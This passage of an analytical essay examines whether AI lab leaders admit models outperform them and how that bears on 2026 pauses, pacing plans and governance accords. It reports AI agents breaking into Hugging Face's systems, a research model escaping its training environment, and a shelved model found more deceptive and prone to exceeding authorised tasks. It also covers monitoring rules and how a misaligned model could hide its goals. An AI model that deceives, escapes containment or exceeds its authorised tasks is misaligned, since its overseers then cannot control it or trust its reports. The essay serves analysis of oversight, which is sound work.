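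Most work has no contest that would show whether a model outperforms people. If a model spots cancers that no doctor can see, later check-ups could confirm that it was right. Manheim's harder example is a model that recommends a drug doctors believe would harm the patient. The doctors would refuse to give it, and nobody would ever learn that it would have worked. The better the model became, the more often its recommendations might look like errors. A lab leader who overrules a model's advice also prevents anyone from finding out whether it was right.

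### Testing the skills that leaders use

Laboratories mostly test models on the work of researchers and engineers, which is easier to score than the work of the people above them. OpenAI sorts AI research into six phases, using a scheme from the research group Epoch AI. The first phase, deciding what to work on, what to continue and where to put resources, is closest to a leader's job. TasteVal omits this phase by giving every participant a fixed problem.

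Some parts of a leader's job can be partly tested. Negotiation depends on persuasion, and models have beaten champion debaters at that, but a negotiator must also know what to concede and whether the other side will keep its word. Hiring is especially hard to test. A company sees how well the people it hired perform, but not how well the rejected candidates would have done, so it can't tell whether a model that preferred one of those candidates was right.

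A business offers a clearer outcome, since it either makes money or doesn't. In 2025, Anthropic let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. The model sold some goods below cost, let customers talk it into discounts, and lost money. That result is too old to be strong evidence about current models. A test in a small shop is also easier to learn from than one in an AI company, because running a shop involves many similar decisions whose results appear within days.

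Companies could test judgement about risk and research by asking for forecasts. Jaffe and Sherburn gave models descriptions of 1,173 experiments, along with the results of earlier experiments from the same attempt, and asked them to predict each score. The simplest forecast is that each score will equal the previous one. Models had closed about half the gap between that forecast's error and the smallest error that random variation allows. On the current trend, they would close 90% of it by October 2030.

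No humans made the same forecasts, but a research head easily could. A company runs many experiments in a week, so it could compare the research head's forecasts with a model's within a month, instead of waiting years for enough major decisions to compare. Predicting experimental results is only one of the skills a research head needs, but it is closer to deciding which research deserves computing power than anything an entry-level researcher is asked to do.

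The study behind *rTaste* ends by proposing a more direct test of this decision. Researchers would give an agent a fixed budget to divide among its own small experiments, let it change its plans after the first results, and see whether the money went to experiments that proved valuable. They would then give human researchers the same budget. A laboratory could include its own executives among them.

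## What lab leaders and AI researchers say about being outperformed

AI companies' published tests compare models with researchers and engineers, so the main evidence about executives is what they say about themselves. They may concede that a model outperformed them on one task, that models are smarter than the best scientists, or that a model would run the company better. Only the last bears directly on who should make decisions about safety.

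### Better at a single task

Early in 2026, Altman posted on X about building an app with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Fortune (2026) reported that he found it fun until he asked Codex for feature ideas and saw that at least a couple were better than his own. "I felt a little useless, and it was sad," he wrote.

The remark is fairly good evidence that he recognised something, because it is narrow and unflattering, and he had both sets of ideas in front of him. But it also advertised an OpenAI product, and he had already conceded this skill to a human colleague. In an October 2025 recording for Conversations with Tyler, *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, he told the economist Tyler Cowen that he used to spend a lot of time on product strategy, but that a colleague was now "much better at it than me", so he left it to her.

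People outside the AI companies made similar admissions. Aditya Agarwal, a former chief technology officer of Dropbox, spent a weekend programming with Claude and wrote that "something I was very good at is now free and abundant", according to SmarterX's *The World's Smartest People Acknowledge AI Can Do What They Do*. The same article recounts a meeting at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, where a senior scientist said that models could do about 90% of what he could. That account is third-hand, since SmarterX, a marketing firm, was retelling a story that the astronomer David Kipping told on his podcast.

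### Better than the best scientists

On 2 November 2026, Altman told an energy conference in Abu Dhabi that the smartest scientists were mostly still ahead of AI in January, but "now it's mostly smarter than them". At the same event, OpenAI announced partnerships with the technology group G42 and Abu Dhabi's state oil company (The Express Tribune, *AI models mostly smarter than top scientists, OpenAI's Altman says*, 2026).

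His timing fits the record in mathematics. Top mathematicians still beat the models that entered First Proof in June, but by October a model was solving problems that experts had failed to solve for years. Whether the claim holds for scientists in general depends on what "mostly" means, since biologists and astronomers do much more than find proofs.

Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Crows That AI Is Now Smarter Than the Brightest Human*, treated Altman's claim as marketing. OpenAI had advertised "PhD-level" intelligence when it released GPT-5 in 2025, and people mocked it because the model obviously fell short. Landymore conceded that in 2026 the boast "appeared to come true, sort of". If a company says the same thing about every new model, it will eventually be right, but customers can't tell from the announcement when that has happened.

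Musk made a similar claim when he launched Grok 4 in July 2025, saying that on academic questions it was "better than PhD level in every subject, no exceptions". A new PhD is well below the best scientists, so even if Musk was right, he was conceding less than Altman did.

Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* described a future AI "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields". *Startups and academics clash* (Barfield, 2025) quoted him as saying that human-level AI "could come as early as 2026". If Altman's November claim is roughly right, Amodei's earliest date was close.

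Hassabis has been the most reluctant of the leaders to say that AI has caught up. In January 2026 he told Kantrowitz (2026), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs*, that getting AI to learn continuously "has not been cracked yet". In February he proposed what became known as the Einstein test, described in *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* (程, 2026). An AI would receive only scientific knowledge from before 1901 and have to work out, without hints, what Einstein published in 1905, including special relativity and the explanation of the photoelectric effect.

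The test is unusually specific, and hardly any physicist would pass it. A model could fail it and still do most research better than every living scientist, so Altman and Hassabis may disagree more about what to call the models than about what the models can do.

Hassabis has also shortened his AGI forecast. 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026) reports that he put AGI three to five years away in June and two to three years away in October. The midpoint of his forecast moved 14 months earlier, from about June 2030 to about April 2029.

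### Better at running the company

Altman told Cowen it would be "shame on me" if OpenAI were not the first big company with an AI chief executive. When Cowen suggested he meant only parts of the company, Altman said he meant all of it. He said an AI would someday "clearly" do a much better job of running OpenAI than he did, and that he found it useful to ask what stood in the way. He expected AIs to mostly run one of OpenAI's larger divisions within a few years.

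He also distinguished the public part of the job from the decisions. He said the public might take much longer to accept an AI in charge, because people trust other people more than they trust AI, even when that is irrational. On most decisions, he said, "maybe the AI is pretty good pretty soon".

Altman went further at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, saying that superintelligence would at some point run a major company better than any executive, "certainly me", and that early versions might be only a couple of years away (Angelo, 2026, *Sam Altman says not even the CEO's job is safe from AI*).

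By July, Altman was saying on another podcast that people "don't really want an AI CEO", as The Next Web's *Eight months ago Altman wanted an AI CEO* reported. The article presented this as a reversal, which is only partly right, because what people want doesn't affect who would do the job better. But Altman also said that AIs "seem to really deeply struggle" with a kind of judgement that people are very good at. That is relevant to who would do the job better, because a chief executive is paid mainly for judgement.

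In Abu Dhabi, Altman said there should be no "handoff to AI". Two weeks later he told the New York Times that he and Brockman agreed that giving AI control would be a "terrible idea", though EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026) reported that they differed on the risks and safeguards. Altman can hold this view and still believe that an AI will one day run OpenAI better than he does. A leader in that position would recognise that a model had surpassed them but keep the job on principle.

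Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned on 22 November, days after Alpöge released his proof of the Riemann hypothesis, that superintelligence was coming soon. He wrote that it was hard to imagine people keeping control of AI "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field". He accused his industry of "lazy thinking" for treating this outcome as inevitable, according to *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans* (Giella, 2026). Wang was describing a future system and did not say that any existing model was better than he was at anything.

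The same goes for Musk's post that day, which promised that SpaceX would use "a lot of SI", short for superintelligence. Altman's remark in 2025 that he did not feel smarter than o3 was about an existing model, but he named no task, so nobody could check it. That leaves few statements by lab leaders that make a definite comparison:

| What the leader concedes | About existing models | About future models |
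|---|---|---|
| AI is better than me at a task | 1 (Altman, early 2026) | 0 |
| AI is better than the best scientists | 1 (Altman, November 2026) | 1 (Amodei, 2024) |
| AI is better than me at running this company | 0 | 2 (Altman, October 2025 and February 2026) |

Altman made four of the five statements in the table. He gives many interviews, so the table is better evidence about him than about lab leaders in general. Still, it is hard to find any lab leader who says an existing model would do their job better.

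### Chief executives in all but name

Lab leaders could hand over their jobs to AI models without saying so. *A model of the final phase*, a forum post from the time of GPT-4.5, argues that the strongest models will increasingly manage the companies that own them. The writer suggested picturing Grok in place of Musk and ChatGPT in place of Altman when thinking about who makes the decisions. The writer thought this might already be half true, because these leaders surely consult their models about tactics and strategy. In this account, the phase would end when a model became as intelligent as the mathematician John von Neumann, after which people would have lost control completely.

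One person who replied thought models fell short of the role in three ways. Models could not stay coherent over long periods, which might take another two and a half years to fix. They were only about as persuasive as people, which might take a year or two to change. They might also lack experience of managing particular staff and customers, although reading about a million people could substitute for that.

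The estimate for persuasion has held up well, since models beat champion debaters in experiments published in June 2026. Coherence has improved but is still a weakness. OpenAI's agents still often needed help with tasks of a few hours, while a chief executive's plans run for years. Nobody has tested whether reading can replace the experience of working with one's own staff.

The argument's weak point is the step from consulting a model to obeying it. Suppose a chief executive asks a model about 100 decisions and follows its recommendation in 98. If the two would have agreed on 80 anyway, the executive deferred in 18 of the 20 disagreements, and the model is effectively in charge. If they would have agreed on 97, the executive deferred in only one of three, and the model is an adviser. An outsider would see the same 98 in both cases. The executive might not know which case they were in either,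 unless they wrote down their own view before asking.

Habit may also slow the process. In October 2025 Altman said that OpenAI was "very far" from having AI agents handle most of its internal messages. He blamed the company rather than the models, saying that it had not tried and that "people get stuck in their own ways of doing things".

### Reasons to claim it and reasons to deny it

Barfield's article pointed out that saying AI is about to surpass people helps to justify the hundreds of billions of dollars companies are spending on computing hardware. Kristian Kersting, an AI researcher at the Technical University of Darmstadt, told Barfield that the companies had made big investments that "have to pay off". Kersting thought even warnings could serve this purpose. A company that calls its technology too dangerous for anyone else to operate is also telling customers that they will depend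 on it.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University offered a kinder explanation. People who are optimistic about current techniques are more likely to join the companies that use them, so executives may sincerely believe claims that most academics reject.

Executives also have reasons to keep quiet about being outperformed. An executive who admits that nobody at the company can check a model's work gives legislators a reason to intervene. Giella reported that after Wang's warning, the Democratic congresswoman Yassamin Ansari called for Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. An executive who says that a model would do the top job better invites the board to ask why it is paying a person to do it. The Next Web observed that a message that people are irreplaceable suits Altman when his tools are blamed for job cuts.

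Together, these incentives favour saying that the models are brilliant and that people remain firmly in charge. Altman said almost exactly this in Abu Dhabi. He may well believe both claims, but he would have had good reason to make them even if he didn't.

How far a statement should change anyone's mind depends on how much likelier the speaker is to make it if they believe it. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 50% chance that an executive believes the company's model is smarter than top scientists. Suppose too that the executive would say so with a probability of 90% if they believed it and 60% if they didn't, because the claim sells products. Hearing it raises the outsider's estimate only to

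0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 60%.

The estimated chance that an executive believes a model would run the company better again starts at 50%. Perhaps only 30% of executives who believed this would admit it, and 3% of those who didn't would say it for effect. Hearing an executive say it would raise the estimate to about 91%, but not hearing it would lower the estimate only to about 42%, because most believers would also stay silent. If these invented figures are roughly right, the absence of such statements from the table is only weak evidence that no lab leader thinks an existing model could do their job better.

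Wang's warning is harder to interpret. It embarrassed his industry, which makes it more credible than a boast. But he also mentioned that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had asked every lab to spend most of its computing power on serving customers rather than on AI that improves itself. That would suit a company with as many users as Meta, and it would most hurt whichever rival was furthest ahead in automating research.

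Hassabis told the Wall Street Journal that regulating a technology nobody yet understands would be worse than not regulating it, which gives him a motive to say that AGI has not arrived. His forecasts have nevertheless moved towards an earlier date, which weakens the case for waiting to regulate. Because this shift goes against his motive, it is more believable than the forecasts.

### What would make a statement credible

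Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a warning that people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Coxon was describing what colleagues believed in private, which outsiders seldom hear. Giving up a job to say this makes the warning more credible because it is evidence of sincerity, but it can't show that the belief is correct. Bode (2026), in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, noted that Coxon had worked at Anthropic for only four months and called the danger "completely unsubstantiated". Coxon was also talking about danger and did not claim that a model had outperformed Anthropic's leaders.

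Bode complained that Altman and Musk had used the resulting fear to argue that the whole industry should slow down. An executive risks little by making such a call, because it commits their company to nothing until its rivals agree.

A lab leader's admission of being outperformed would be much more convincing if they showed the board a record of a model usually being right when the two disagreed about which research to fund, and proposed that the model allocate part of the budget. The leader would be giving up some authority, and the claim would be about a specific task and open to checking by the board. A statement to investors in a share prospectus would also be more convincing than a podcast remark, because investors can sue over false statements in a prospectus.

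Admitting a mistake is a smaller sacrifice, but it still matters. *Sam Altman Warned AI Could Lead to a 'Jobs Apocalypse'* (Small, 2026) reported that in May 2026 Altman said he had expected AI to eliminate far more entry-level office jobs by then, and was "delighted to be wrong". In August, TechSpot's *We've all been too ambitious* (2026) reported his view that old habits were delaying the change, and cited a survey in which about 49% of American adults used chatbots, up from 33% two years earlier. Most researchers were making a different mistake by underestimating how quickly AI would improve.

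### What researchers and forecasters expected

In October 2023, AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. The group's previous survey, in 2022, had put that date 13 years later, at 2060.

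The surveyed researchers gave AI an even chance of being able to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium problems, within 27 years, by about 2050. OpenAI's model resolved the Navier–Stokes question in September 2026, less than three years after the survey and about 24 years before the forecast's midpoint. The researchers hadn't necessarily ruled out 2026, since an even chance by 2050 still allows some chance of a much earlier date.

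AI researchers' answers also depended heavily on wording. When AI Impacts asked when machines would be able to do every task, the date for a 50% chance was 2047, but it moved to 2116 when the question was about every occupation. A 69-year gap between answers to such similar questions suggests that the researchers had no settled view of the future.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, ran a tournament from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Eighty-nine were "superforecasters", people with excellent records on earlier questions, and the rest were mostly experts on particular risks. The institute checked their short-term forecasts in 2025. AI systems had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad that July. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance, and the experts 8.6%.

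The Brier score, a standard measure of forecasting error, is the square of the gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. On this question the superforecasters scored 0.95 and the experts 0.84. One surprise is weak evidence of poor forecasting, because a good forecaster who gives 2.3% to 43 different events should expect about one of them to happen. But both groups also gave less than even odds to the scores that models later reached on three other benchmarks. The experts gave those results 21%, 25% and 44%, and the superforecasters 9%, 7% and 20%.

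The superforecasters had a good record on elections and wars, but they made larger errors about AI than the experts did, which is a reason for boards to be cautious about relying on outside forecasters. The experts knew more about the technology, though they also underestimated the pace of progress.

More than three-quarters of respondents to a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI, Barfield reported in March 2025. This prediction is harder to check because respondents gave no date, and people can argue about whether the methods behind the 2026 models count as the approaches of 2025. None of these surveys asked researchers whether a model already did their work better than they did, though the answers would have been the most direct evidence of recognition.

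Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers and executives on a podcast, published *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* on 13 November 2026. Patel wrote that earlier that year they would have put superintelligence at least the better part of a decade away. They now expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason was AI's rapid progress in mathematics.

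Patel stated the old view, the new one, the reason for the change and the dates, so readers can judge the revision. The reason is open to challenge, because a computer can check a proof, but much of an AI researcher's work can't be checked that way. Patel also had less to lose by publishing a new forecast than an executive who has raised money on the old one or promised regulators that there is plenty of time.

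## What recognition would change in safety and governance decisions

Leaders' decisions are better evidence than their statements of whether recognition matters, because an executive who stops a training run may lose money and a lead over rivals, while giving an interview risks little. Decisions are also harder to interpret, because a leader who believes a model has better judgement than they do could respond in several ways, and most decisions have more than one cause.

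### Five ways a leader might respond

Leaders might become more cautious because nobody at the company can check the model's work any longer. Suppose that 5% of the safety arguments a model writes contain a serious hidden flaw. Reviewers who can follow the arguments catch nine in ten of these flaws, so 0.5% of all the arguments are flawed and get through. Reviewers who can't follow them catch one in five, so 4% are flawed and get through, eight times as many. The company then has more reason to slow down, even though the model is no less reliable than before.

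The same belief could lead a leader to defer to the model, accepting its judgement without checking it. If the leader makes the right decision 70% of the time and the model 85%, following the model every time would halve the mistakes. This reasoning fails if the model's goals differ from the company's, since its better judgement would then help it hide the difference. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, opposed handing the future over to AI, but wrote that many people had realised how strong the pressure to do so would be. Once superintelligence exists, every known alternative may look worse in some way.

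Recognition could also make a company hurry, because a lead is worth more when models improve quickly. In the earlier example of leaders with IQ-like scores, a company six months ahead of its rival is 2.5 points ahead if models gain 5 points a year, and 60 points ahead if they gain 120. A leader who cares about safety may want that lead as much as one who cares about profit. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argued that a company can do more to move others towards safer practices when it is ahead, but conceded that being ahead also accelerates the field.

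Leaders in denial would raise the standard for calling a model smarter than themselves whenever a model met it, so they would never see a reason to act. They might accept that the model proves theorems better than anyone, then decide that theorems were never a good measure of judgement. Some of these revisions would be right, because a model can be excellent at one task and poor at another.

Finally, a leader might recognise that a model has surpassed them and change nothing, because rivals would carry on. Suppose a chief executive thinks the race has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe, and that this would fall to 5% if every company slowed down but only to 9.5% if theirs did so alone. Slowing down alone would give up the company's lead to reduce the risk by half a percentage point, so the executive might call for a joint slowdown but keep racing until the other companies agreed to one.

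Some of these responses look the same from outside. A leader in denial and one who feels trapped by rivals both keep to their plans, and only private documents or later testimony could show the reason. Deference looks like ordinary use of a good adviser unless somebody recorded what the leader thought before asking the model. Evidence that recognition made a company hurry would have to show it spending more or moving faster afterwards than it had already planned.

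When a company pauses training, it is easy to confuse caution with a reaction to an accident. The reason is often clearer from how the pause ends than from how it starts. A company that resumes once it has fixed a security hole probably paused because of the hole. If it waits until people can check the model's work again, it probably paused because they no longer could.

### The decisions of 2026

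The table below sorts decisions by the reasons people gave for them. "Test result" means that a model reached, or might have reached, a standard the company had set, whether or not it had surpassed anyone there. "Rising ability" means that the decision-maker cited how capable models were becoming.

| Date | Decider | Decision | Stated reason or aim | Kind of reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August | OpenAI | Restrict work on Astra | Could not rule out critical cyber ability | Test result |
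| 18 August | OpenAI | Disclose a two-week training pause and keep its largest run on hold | Security incident, Astra's result, rapid internal progress | Incident, test result and rising ability |
| Early September | Jacob Coxon, Anthropic researcher | Resign | Companies racing to build self-improving AI | Expected future ability |
| Mid-September | Dario Amodei | Call for slower progress | AI speeding up its own development; the incident | Rising ability and incident |
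| 20 September | OpenAI | Pause training until 1 October | A model gained limited internet access | Incident |
| 28 September (reported) | OpenAI | Shelve GPT-6.1 Astra | Fell short in alignment tests | Test result |
| 29 September | White House and AI companies | Sign a voluntary accord | Stronger internal controls | General risk |
| 9 November | Six countries and ten companies | Sign the Paris Call | Outside testing and shared alerts | General risk |
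| November | US and Chinese presidents | Discuss joint guardrails | Human control of AI | General risk |
| 23 November | UN Secretary-General | Call for a global framework | Managing AI's risks | General risk |
| 30 November | Anthropic | Delay its next model and limit the use of new ones | Preventing full self-improvement | Rising ability |
| 4 December | Jared Kaplan, Anthropic | Publish data on the company's progress | Avoiding self-improvement without oversight | Rising ability and a rival's example |

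Nobody in the table gave outside pressure as a reason, but people seldom admit to giving in to it. TechSpot's *OpenAI slows AI development after rogue agents raise alarms* (2026) linked the August slowdown to Bernie Sanders's threat of Senate action.

### OpenAI's pauses and its shelved model

OpenAI restricted work on Astra under its existing *Preparedness Framework*. Once a model reaches the critical level, the framework requires safeguards during development as well as before release. A group of senior staff recommends what to do, OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision.

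On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the critical level for cyberattacks, a conclusion it had come to the night before. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company would also slow the model's development until it had the right safeguards.

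A model reaches this level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. Few people could do that, but the rule doesn't depend on how the model compares with OpenAI's security staff or its executives. The decision does resemble the cautious response in that OpenAI acted without having established that Astra was at the critical level, because it could not rule that out.

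Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release. The two main reasons the company gave were the Astra result and an incident in which models it was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. It also said that rapid progress in its own research had "added urgency". ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) presented the pause as a response to the incident, which fits OpenAI's use of the time to strengthen its research environments and extend its monitoring.

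According to the statement, OpenAI's largest planned training run was also still on hold while smaller runs produced more evidence that its models behaved as intended. Better security alone would not end the hold. This is OpenAI's clearest example of the cautious response, because the company was waiting to learn more about the models. But the incident had given it a concrete reason to doubt their behaviour, so it could have kept the run on hold without anyone believing that a model had better judgement than they did.

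OpenAI reported that these measures caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" and estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing power used by the monitored work. The expense and delays make it more likely that the company meant what it wrote about the danger.

Under OpenAI's new monitoring rules, automated systems investigate suspicious activity, and the most serious alerts go to staff. If staff can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. This suits people who may not understand what a model is doing, because they are expected to pause when they are unsure. But OpenAI also expected that models would soon do most of its security work, including defending against other models. The company would then depend on models' judgement for its security, and staff would have to decide how much of that work to check.

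Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that by 11 September Altman was discussing with staff a voluntary pause, to be coordinated with rival companies. Siddiqui thought rivals might be hard to persuade. OpenAI was also so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. The shortage was unrelated to safety, but it would have made slowing down less of a sacrifice.

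OpenAI did pause training on 20 September, but it acted alone and for a different reason. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that a research model had got out of a restricted training environment. Altman had been willing to discuss slowing down beforehand, but training stopped only after this incident. The pause lasted until 1 October. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, described two changes that addressed the failure: frontier training now ran without live internet access, and a central system could cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

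During the pause, OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) quoted the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble keeping to authorised tasks. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so it had evidently withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because of the model's behaviour rather than its high ability.

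### Anthropic's plan to slow down

Amodei's writing over the year shows how long a leader can go on expecting superhuman AI before calling for slower progress. In January he warned of a "real danger" that superhuman intelligence would do civilisation-level damage without fast and intelligent intervention, according to Axios' *Anthropic's warning to the world* (2026). In *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June, he compared politicians to Treebeard, the Tolkien character who takes a day to say hello. He noted that models could barely program four years earlier but now did most of the programming at the leading AI companies.

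In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for a slowdown. He wrote that two things had convinced him over the previous few months: AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and the Hugging Face incident had shown what misaligned agents could do. He feared that in six to twelve months a similar but more capable group of agents could cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

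He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with access like an employee's, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress, and that democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first proposal. The other two depended on other companies and governments.

Amodei also said he had not supported earlier calls for a pause because models in 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about deception or other dangerous behaviour. By 2026, he thought they were an "almost endless gold mine" of such evidence, and that even one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk. On this argument, more capable models make safety research more urgent and more productive, whether or not they have surpassed Amodei at anything.

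Amodei came closer to naming superior ability as a reason in his November essay. He wrote that AI was "surpassing human capabilities in domain after domain", which made the trade-offs more acute. He still considered stopping infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he believed companies could build it safely. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz complained that Amodei asserted this optimism more than he argued for it.

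Anthropic took two steps of its own. It would wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using that model in research to make future models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reported that the wait could grow over time. Anthropic also delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026).

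The 14-day wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compared AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He thought the September essay had proposed slowing from 90 km/h to 50 when the only safe choice was to stop, and that the new offer would slow only to about 85. He assumed, for the sake of argument, that six more generations of Claude would follow once self-improvement took off. Six waits of 14 days would then add at most 84 days, compared with 12 to 18 months for waits of 60 to 90 days. Either delay could be shorter, because Anthropic could keep using its older models for the research.

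Parekh noted that Anthropic's shares rose by about 8% in early trading after the announcement, having fallen below their initial price the week before. The delay may still hurt the company if a rival gets ahead. In September, Karpf (2026) had pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for it to slow down. Altman and Musk both responded favourably to the call, but Karpf objected to letting the industry regulate itself. A company in the lead has an interest in rules that preserve the current ranking, although this doesn't show that its concern is false.

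Anthropic also continued to accelerate. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) contrasted Amodei's appeal with METR's finding that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic published data on how much of its research AI performed, and wrote that it would expect the figures to change if companies coordinated on pacing. This is close to the fifth response, because Anthropic's leaders saw a reason to slow down but left most of the slowing until other companies would join them.

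Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote about how such coordination might work. Pachocki had proposed that companies commit to limits, based partly on perplexity, that they would not cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a set milestone. This would make the cautious response a rule, since models could advance only as fast as people learned to check them.

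Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's figures, but warned that the measure doesn't account for reinforcement learning. A company could stay within the limit and still use reinforcement learning to make its models much better at research. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, thought the limit would help, but less than other proposals, partly because companies could get round it. For example, a developer could build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. It would predict ordinary text badly, so its perplexity would make it look weaker than it was.

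Kaplan's stated reason for avoiding AI self-improvement without human oversight was uncertainty about alignment. That uncertainty is a reason to be careful with any powerful model, whether or not it has better judgement than Kaplan.

### Two researchers who agreed about the danger

Jacob Coxon announced that he was resigning from Anthropic in early September, on the same day that OpenAI revealed its solution to a Millennium problem. His explanation was about the companies, although the timing could suggest that the proof persuaded him. According to Axios, he accused OpenAI and Anthropic of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", and said he would rather leave than contribute.

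Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him about the danger. Hubinger put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade above 10%, and wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. But he believed the company was trying its best, and he stayed in his job.

The two men shared a belief about what AI might do but made opposite decisions. They differed in whether they trusted Anthropic and, presumably, in where they thought they could do the most good. If this is true of lab leaders too, an outsider who knows that a leader recognises a model's superiority can infer little about what that leader will do. However, neither man could stop a training run. A resignation can influence those who can, and Siddiqui listed resignations and former researchers' warnings among the events behind OpenAI's more cautious tone that month.

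### What governments decided, and on whose word

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed with President Trump on 29 September, is a set of voluntary commitments. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

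Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explained that an executive order issued on the same day as the accord told federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" for all AI, without changing the legal definition. The term would cover even a spam filter, so the accord's name does not show that the government has recognised AI as superhuman.

Some American officials drew the opposite conclusion from the companies' warnings. On the day of Coxon's announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States could not pause because "the Chinese won't pause", and that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead. His statement combines the argument for hurrying with the argument that nobody can slow down alone. James Miller predicted in 2013 that rival powers would reason this way even if both understood the danger.

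The US and China nevertheless talked. Amodei credited the White House with setting up an incident-reporting hotline with China after a September summit. Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Shenzhen in November. Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reported that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account called for AI to stay "always under human control". Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) reported that no written statement from the talks included that commitment.

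The agreement Bessent described is weak evidence of what either president believes about the models' abilities, because a government could want human control for different reasons. It could believe that machines judge worse than people, fear that they will judge better but pursue different goals, or simply want to avoid a war that neither side chose.

Other initiatives required less or came from people with less power. On 9 November, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reported that the signatories promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The signatories included France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not the United States, China, Google or Meta.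 Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework with independent oversight within a year, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). He has no power to make them do so.

Officials rely heavily on companies for information about the newest models, as they did when OpenAI briefed Washington on Astra. Anthropic wrote that the world cannot see what is going on inside AI labs. Even METR, whose staff worked inside Anthropic, could not freely publish most of its best evidence for its overall conclusions about risk, though it could freely publish the conclusions.

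Companies also tell officials different things in different settings. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, accused technology companies of warning the public about danger while paying lobbyists to do the opposite. He cited OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in states including Massachusetts. Officials would overestimate how much regulation the company wanted if they heard only its public warnings, and might underestimate the danger if they heard only its lobbyists.

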